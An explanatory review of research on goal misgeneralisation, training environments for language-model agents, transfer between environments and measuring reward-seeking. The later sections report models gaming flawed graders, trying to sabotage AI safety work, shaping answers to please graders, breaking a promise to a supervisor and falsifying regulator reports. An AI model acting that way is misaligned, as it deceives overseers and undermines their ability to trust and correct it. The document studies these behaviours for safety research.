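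In two of the games, agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the proxy until about 10% of the levels contradicted it. In the third, the figure was about 1%. In the game with cheese in the corner, 1% was enough to stop agents pursuing the proxy under every regret-based method. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

The methods differed in how well they could measure regret, which depends on the best possible reward. That number is unknown in most environments, so one version used the highest reward the agent had ever obtained on the level. In these simple grids, the researchers could also calculate the true maximum. Using it, ACCEL avoided the proxy in all three games at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

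ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in a version of Keys and Chests when it used an estimate of the maximum reward to calculate regret. If the best possible reward on a level is 3, but the agent gets 1 and has never done better, its regret is 2 but is estimated as zero. The adversary then drops a level that the agent needs to practise. This error is especially likely on levels with few chests, because an agent rarely does well on them by luck.

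Replay also can't help if the original mixture has no levels where pursuing the proxy goal fails, because it then has no such levels to store. ACCEL could still succeed in that case, but only if its edits created them, for example by moving the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that current methods don't always find the minimax-regret policy. Their experiments support the general approach, but the guarantee applies only to an ideal version that always finds that policy.

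### Whether these agents have goals

One could object that "goal" is too strong a word for what a network has when it has learned to run right. The program that moved right at random collected almost as many coins as the trained agent, and nobody would say that program has a goal.

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues gives the objection some support. Their algorithm trains two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward. The critic predicted the most reward at the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, moving away from where the critic predicted the most reward. If "goal" means a single target that the whole network represents and works towards, this network didn't have one.

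Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if the model performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. The definition explicitly doesn't require the model to have a desire or an internal representation of the goal. They call a failure in a new setting goal misgeneralisation only if the model could also achieve the intended goal there, perhaps after a little tuning. Otherwise, they treat the failure as a lack of skill.

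Langosco and colleagues use a more mathematical definition, which compares two explanations of a trajectory τ. In the first, an "agent" chose its actions to earn some reward R. In the second, a "device" followed a fixed rule from observations to actions. The probability of the trajectory under the first explanation is an average over possible rewards, each weighted by its prior probability:

P_agent(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) × prior(R)

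The second probability is a similar average over fixed rules. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it gets a low reward and the agent explanation is, on average, more probable.

They tried this on a 20 × 20 grid. They calculated a probability of over 99.9% that paths leading efficiently to the goal's old location came from an agent, and 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The test separated the two kinds of failure, but the researchers had scripted these paths themselves rather than taking them from trained networks. They also concede that the calculation is impractical in complex environments and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to define.

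These definitions answer the objection by using "goal" only to summarise what an agent achieves across many situations. That is enough to predict that the agent will run past a coin in a new level, but not to conclude that it plans or would resist correction. Several goals can also fit the same behaviour. For example, before the test with the passable wall, "go right" and "go to the wall" described the CoinRun agent equally well.

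### Generating tasks on a large scale

Training can vary the tasks as well as the levels. In XLand, which DeepMind introduced in 2021, a program generates both three-dimensional worlds and the games agents play in them. The training process selects games to suit an agent's current ability, and DeepMind tested the agents on games held out of training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. Its successor, XLand 2.0 (2023), added rules that an agent has to discover by experiment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention models that learn to generate playable environments as another possible source of levels.

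Selecting tasks by difficulty doesn't necessarily expose a proxy goal. Suppose a mouse always goes to the corner, so it never finds cheese placed anywhere else. A filter that drops tasks with a success rate of zero, like those used in reinforcement learning for language models, would remove the levels that could correct this behaviour. A regret-based method with accurate estimates would keep those levels, because their regret is as high as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that researchers had not yet studied selection by diversity or learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

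Even a generator that varies the environment leaves some things fixed. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that another team had trained in simulated three-dimensional worlds full of obstacles. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed in every episode, and it received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. A partner was sometimes present, and throughout training it always visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

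When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties. It scored far worse than a policy that moved at random, even though its observations included the rewards it had just received. When they instead turned its view upside down, it only got stuck. The agent's original developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

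Designers can't easily list every such fixed feature in advance. Shah and colleagues point out that training data for real systems also leave out many conditions that could change, such as a pandemic or a major war. Their examples show that a change in conditions can lead an agent to competently pursue the wrong goal, but not how often this happens, because they designed most of the examples to produce the failure. They proposed varying many fixed features one at a time and counting how many of the changes cause it.

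## Training environments for language-model agents: which skills and habits carry over

A language-model agent works on a task over many steps by using software, for example to search a website or edit a program's files. Developers train these agents with reinforcement learning in simulated environments and hope that what an agent learns there will carry over to software it has never used. The agent might carry over a skill, such as writing good search queries, or a habit, such as admitting failure.

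### The parts of one environment

An environment might simulate a hotel-booking service. In one task, a customer wants to move her stay from Friday to Saturday and pay at most $150.

| Part | In the hotel example |
|---|---|
| Task | The customer's request, her price limit and the bookings that exist at the start |
| Simulated software | A database of hotels, rooms and bookings, with code that updates it |
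| Tools | Commands that list free rooms, make a booking or cancel one |
| Observations | The customer's messages and the text that each command returns |
| Limit | At most 20 turns |
| Grader | A check that the customer ends up with one booking, on Saturday, for $150 or less |

The agent reads the request, writes some reasoning and issues a command. The software runs the command and returns text, which the agent reads before choosing its next step. To book a room, for example, the agent needs the room's internal number, which the customer doesn't know, so it has to list the free rooms first. Another language model often plays the customer and answers the agent's questions. The episode ends when the customer stops the conversation or the agent reaches the turn limit. The grader then calculates the reward that GRPO or a similar algorithm uses to train the agent.

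*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a set of rules that a computer can run. The rules determine which actions are available, how the software changes, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A task adds a goal, constraints, a starting situation and a test for success. One booking system can therefore support thousands of tasks.

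Small differences in the rules change what an agent experiences. For *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in five text-based environments. One, a simulated household called AlfWorld, returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid command, while another, a grid world called BabyAI, lists the valid actions at every step. The turn limits in training ranged from 5 in a question-answering environment to 30 in AlfWorld. A short limit gives an agent little practice in situations that arise late in an episode, as with the apples and shields in the previous section.

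Grading is harder when a task has several correct solutions. An agent may be able to look up two hotels in either order, so a grader that requires one exact sequence of commands would reject good work. A grader that looks only at the final database can't judge a task such as finding the cheapest hotel, which leaves the database unchanged. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, combine the two approaches:

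R = α × R_traj + (1 − α) × R_state − γ × P_length

R_traj measures how well the agent's commands match a reference solution, R_state measures whether the final database is right, and P_length is a penalty for using too many commands. The weights α and γ set the balance among these terms. Of the several values of α tested, 0.5 worked best, and using R_traj or R_state alone gave worse results.

### How developers build environments

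Training on real online services is expensive, and slow responses can disrupt it. A language model can imitate a service instead, but it may invent results. Many developers therefore have language models write small working programs that behave like real services.

Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese delivery company used this process on a large scale to train an open model with 560 billion parameters. An automated pipeline starts from a short description of a domain, then writes a set of tools, a database design and the code for both. Tests and a debugging program check the code, and more than 95% of the designs become working tools. Each domain has over 60 tools and a map of which tools need the output of others.

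To create one environment, the pipeline picks a chain of tools from this map and fills a database with the records the chain needs. It then generates a task description, a user profile and grading criteria. Finally, it adds more tools until the environment has at least 20, so that the agent has to choose among them. It adds a tool only if the database already contains everything the tool requires. Otherwise, a correct series of commands could fail because of a missing record, and training would discourage a good solution.

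Meituan reports training on over 10,000 environments in more than 20 domains, with up to 32,000 running at once on about 400 machines. More can run at once than there are distinct environments, probably because each attempt at a task needs its own copy. For programming tasks, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computer system where it can search and edit files and run commands. For search tasks, the pipeline links facts from Wikipedia pages into a question, hides names and dates, and discards questions found to have more than one right answer.

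Real services return errors and incomplete results more often than simulated ones. Meituan therefore adds such faults to its environments and increases them as training proceeds, much as robotics engineers randomise friction and textures. The finished model scored 88.2% on τ²-Bench, a test of simulated customer service. The model's size, earlier training and example data also affect this score, so it doesn't show how much the environments contributed.

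Universities also build environments, often with companies. *EnvFactory* comes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), Huawei and two British universities. It uses one agent to find descriptions of real online tools, a second to write the code and a third to test it. The system produced 85 environments with 842 tools in seven domains, including finance, travel and office work.

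### Attempts, tasks and environments

These totals are hard to compare because developers count different things. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ways to expand an agent's training. In the hotel example, trajectory scaling would record more attempts at moving the same customer's stay. Task scaling would add new requests to the same booking system, such as finding a room for a wheelchair user. Environment scaling would add software with different commands, rules or feedback.

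New code doesn't necessarily make a new environment. If a developer rewrites the hotel database in another programming language and every command still returns the same text, the agent's experience is unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the difference between environments E and E′ by what an agent could observe:

d(E, E′) = max over policies π of D(P(record | π, E), P(record | π, E′))

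A record contains the observations, actions and feedback over a fixed number of steps, and D measures the distance between two probability distributions. The distance d is zero if every policy in the chosen set would produce the same records in both environments.

By this measure, the gap between Meituan's 10,000 environments and the 85 in *EnvFactory* is smaller than it looks. Meituan's environments have one task each, and together they draw on the tool collections of 20-odd domains. Two environments from the same domain can share many tools, although the agent sees a different selection in each. *EnvFactory* instead has an average of 30 training conversations per environment.

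Zhang and colleagues argue that agents need environment scaling because practice under fixed rules leaves them unprepared when the rules change. Their position paper includes no experiments, so the evidence has to come from studies that train agents in one environment and test them in others.

### Transfer between five environments

Xi and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GRPO with eight attempts at each task. Besides AlfWorld and BabyAI, their environments were WebShop (an online shop), SearchQA (questions to answer with a search engine) and TextCraft (crafting items as in the game Minecraft).

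They first divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones, according to how often the untrained 7B model solved them. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the model's score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on the hard tasks raised it to 81.4, so training on easy tasks had produced most of the same improvement. Less carried over in SearchQA, where the score on hard questions rose from 10.4 to 21.1 after training on easy ones and to 27.0 after training on hard ones.

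Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones, but this order gave the best overall score in only five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

Gains were much smaller in environments that an agent hadn't trained in. Training raised the 7B model's score by an average of 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the other four. For the 3B model, the gains were 51 and 3.3 points. The table shows the 7B model's scores:

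| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| AlfWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

About 60% of the total gain in unseen environments came from tests in BabyAI. Without them, the average gain would be less than 2 points. Xi and colleagues suggest that gains are largest in BabyAI and TextCraft because these environments require little background knowledge. Gains are smallest in AlfWorld and SearchQA, perhaps because they are strict about the form of a command or answer and give little feedback.

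Training in SearchQA raised the agent's score in WebShop by 18.5 points, the largest improvement in an unseen environment. An untrained agent tended to paste the customer's whole request into the shop's search bar. The agent trained in SearchQA had learned to search for the key details and find the relevant parts of the results, which is useful in both environments.

The largest loss came when the agent trained in BabyAI was tested in WebShop, where its score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. According to Xi and colleagues, the agent had come to depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions and chose invalid ones without it. This would resemble the CoinRun agent's reliance on the coin's fixed position. But the 3B model's results don't fit the explanation well. Training it in BabyAI raised its WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, although its AlfWorld score dropped from 13.2 to 4.5.

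Agents also failed in different ways in unfamiliar environments. Xi and colleagues had another language model classify the failures. In WebShop, losing track of earlier steps or contradicting them accounted for 4.3% of failures among agents trained in WebShop and 21.9% among agents trained in other environments.

An agent can learn a second environment without getting worse at the first. When the 7B model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft, it scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than after training in TextCraft alone. Its WebShop score stayed at about 86. Training in all five environments one after another gave results similar to training on a mixture of them, though the model did forget some of what it had learned in AlfWorld and SearchQA. These results are consistent with earlier evidence that a model forgets little when it trains on its own responses.

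The order had a larger effect on environments left out of training. Agents trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft than agents trained in the reverse order, and 10 points higher in AlfWorld. Ending with BabyAI could also undo earlier progress. The agent trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, but 23.0 after further training in BabyAI.

Training in an environment was the dependable way to make these two small models good at it. Larger models may transfer more of what they learn, since they already know more about software, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

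### More environments or more problems

If transfer from a single environment is weak, a developer can train on many. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on random selections of 50 and 75 of their 85 environments, and on the full set. They fine-tuned the models on example conversations, then trained them with reinforcement learning. They measured accuracy on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a tool-use benchmark.

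Accuracy rose with each increase in the number of environments, but it rose more from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. Xu and colleagues interpret this as diminishing returns and suggest that later environments overlapped with earlier ones. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would be smaller even if every environment contributed equally. The larger sets probably also supplied more training conversations, which may account for some of the gain.

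Comparisons with other teams' models suggest that the number of training environments is a poor predictor of how much a model improves. Across four benchmarks, the untrained 4B model averaged 24.1. A published version trained on 526 environments averaged 25.5, one trained on 191 averaged 29.6, and the *EnvFactory* version, trained on 85, averaged 30.8. The teams also used different methods, so the design of the environments may not explain the whole difference.

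Results also varied by domain. On τ²-Bench, the 8B model's score for airline customer service rose from 32% to 44%, but its score for telecoms support fell from 22% to 13%. Telecoms scores fell at all three model sizes. Part of the reason may be that the seven training domains included travel but not telecoms.

A cleaner comparison keeps the number of problems fixed. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, had a language model write four types of programming puzzle:

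| Puzzle type | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Induction | Write a program that produces the right outputs |
| Abduction | Find an input that produces a given output |
| Deduction | Work out the output for a given input |
| Fuzzing | Find a valid input that makes a program fail a test |

Researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 induction puzzles and another on a mix of 5,000 puzzles of each type. The mixed copy did better on mathematics, which neither had practised. On programming problems, it did slightly worse than the induction copy when given one attempt but better when given ten. The induction copy also got better at easy programming problems but worse at medium ones, while the mixed copy did not show this trade-off.

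Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B, another open model, also did better on mathematics after training on the 20,000 mixed puzzles than on 25,000 real problems from programming contests. They also solved more programming problems when given ten attempts at each. Raising the number of contest problems to 81,000 improved Qwen3-8B little further, so adding more of them wasn't a good substitute for variety.

Sancaktar and colleagues call each puzzle type an environment, but the model only writes one answer and receives one grade, without using tools or having to react to anything. The four types might count as different tasks in a single environment under Zhang and colleagues' definitions. Working out a program's output is also step-by-step calculation, so deduction puzzles may have given the model fairly direct practice for mathematics. The experiment supports varying the form of the problems, but it is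 weaker evidence of whether an agent can handle new software.

### Rewarding honesty and similar traits

The habits a grader rewards can also affect behaviour in other settings. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI reported an experiment on this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote conversations that put these traits under pressure in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering, with grading criteria for each. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical study the assistant cited earlier is real. A good answer withdraws the claim and doesn't invent another source.

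These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement-learning data, and OpenAI's standard mixture made up the rest. A baseline model started from the same weights and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on the standard mixture. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.61 on average and the baseline scored 0.41.

That comparison is in-distribution. Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran 53 other tests, covering deception, cheating on programming tasks, safety and health advice. The trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of them, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Its improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and it did significantly worse on 3.

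They varied the added 5% to find out what caused the improvement:

| Subjects of the added conversations | What the grader rewarded | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve domains | The traits | Better on 44 of 53 tests |
| All except health and science | The traits | Better on health and mental-health tests |
| Health only | The traits | Better on 17 of 19 non-health tests, 14 of them significantly |
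| All twelve domains | General helpfulness | No significant improvement on any of 10 tests |

The health-only model improved on tasks unrelated to medicine. On programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating, it scored 0.40 for not cheating, compared with 0.14 for the baseline. It also did better on a test for deceptive reasoning, scoring 0.66 compared with 0.60. The difference on a set of general misalignment questions was small and could be due to chance.

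The prompts in the last row of the table were the same as in the first, but a grader that rewarded general helpfulness made different responses more likely. Describing a reinforcement-learning dataset by its prompts alone therefore leaves out much of what determines the result.

One explanation is emergent misalignment in reverse, in which rewarding honesty on one subject strengthens an honest character in general. Or the tests may resemble the training conversations more than their subjects suggest, because admitting an invented source and admitting failure on a programming task both require honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues regard this shared tendency as part of their hypothesis. But across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only 0.11, so a single underlying trait can't account for most of the differences in scores.

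OpenAI trained the models, ran all the tests and wrote many of them. The reported uncertainty covers variation between test examples but not between repeated training runs, so differences between two runs could be partly due to chance. The trait-trained model also scored 7.1 points higher on a difficult programming benchmark. That gain is hard to attribute to honesty and might reflect chance variation between training runs.

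Refusals explain only some of the gains. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

The trait-trained model was also harder to steer toward harmful behavior. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on five health tests from 0.40 to 0.14, but the trait-trained model's only from 0.46 to 0.34. An instruction to be a careful adviser helped both about equally. In another experiment, the trait-trained model became less broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful medical advice than a model without any reinforcement learning. This second comparison doesn't separate the effect of the traits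 from that of reinforcement learning in general.

### Flawed graders

If a grader rejects correct work, as with the missing records in Meituan's databases, the agent learns to avoid good solutions. If it accepts work that only looks correct, the agent can learn reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the task as intended. In both cases, collecting more tasks with the same grader repeats the mistake.

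Reward hacking can come with other misbehaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on texts about reward hacking, then trained them in environments with flawed graders. The models learned to exploit the graders and, at about the same point in training, started to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage work on AI safety. In the UK AI Security Institute's replication with open models (March 2026), training in environments with flawed graders didn't consistently make models misbehave more widely.

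### Testing what good behaviour depends on

An agent may behave well because it has learned to be honest, or because it expects a grader to reward honesty. It behaves the same way in both cases as long as graders reward honesty, just as "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour on every CoinRun training level. Researchers can tell the two apart only by changing what the agent believes about the grader.

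In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research developed a way to measure reward-seeking, which they define as basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a model had to give a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

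Such reasoning is useful evidence, but a model may act on its beliefs without writing them down, or it may distrust claims in its prompt. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on invented articles and textbook passages that presented a belief about the grader as fact.

Changing only a model's belief about what graders prefer isn't enough to show whether it is trying to please them. Python programmers can often write the same operation as a loop or as a more compact "list comprehension". If a model reads in documents that graders prefer comprehensions and then uses more of them, it may be doing so to please the grader, because it has concluded that users like them, or simply because the documents made comprehensions more familiar.

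Højmark and colleagues therefore train two copies of a model. For the first copy, the documents state that graders prefer comprehensions and that OpenAI's leadership prefers loops. For the second, they state the reverse. The researchers then calculate

grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second

Some invented numbers show how this separates the explanations:

| What the model follows | First copy | Second copy | Grader gap |
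|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 70% | 30% | +40 points |
| OpenAI's leadership | 30% | 70% | −40 points |
| Its own habit of using comprehensions | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The researchers applied the method to several versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They used three features of coding style and also tested conflicts with users' preferences and with an invented EU regulation. Later versions sided with the grader more often. When the conflict was between two other authorities, the gap stayed close to zero, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to any authority.

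They then applied the method to honesty. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish its task without it. One copy of the model had learned that graders reward finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. What the copies had learned made little difference to how often they kept the promise early in the run, but a large difference late in the run. A second test, in which the model comes under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, gave the same result.

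The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another organisation had trained to exploit graders had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The gap grew much less for a similar version of Kimi K2.5, whose makers also thought it had learned the behaviour less strongly. Three other models were trained to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and on a set of short programming tasks each sided most with the one it was trained to please.

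The trend comes from a single training run. The tested versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't describe the model OpenAI released. The method measures how much behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader, but it doesn't show why. A model might seek approval for its own sake or to avoid further changes to its weights.

Jagadeesh and colleagues considered whether their trait-trained model had only learned to recognise tests. On 16 tests built from real use of OpenAI's products, which should be harder to recognise, the model did better than the baseline on 14. Its average improvement on these 16 was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 points across all 53 tests. The same method could check this more directly, by giving two copies of the trait-trained model opposite beliefs about the grader. If both copies stayed equally honest, the model's honesty probably wouldn't depend on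 expecting a reward for it.
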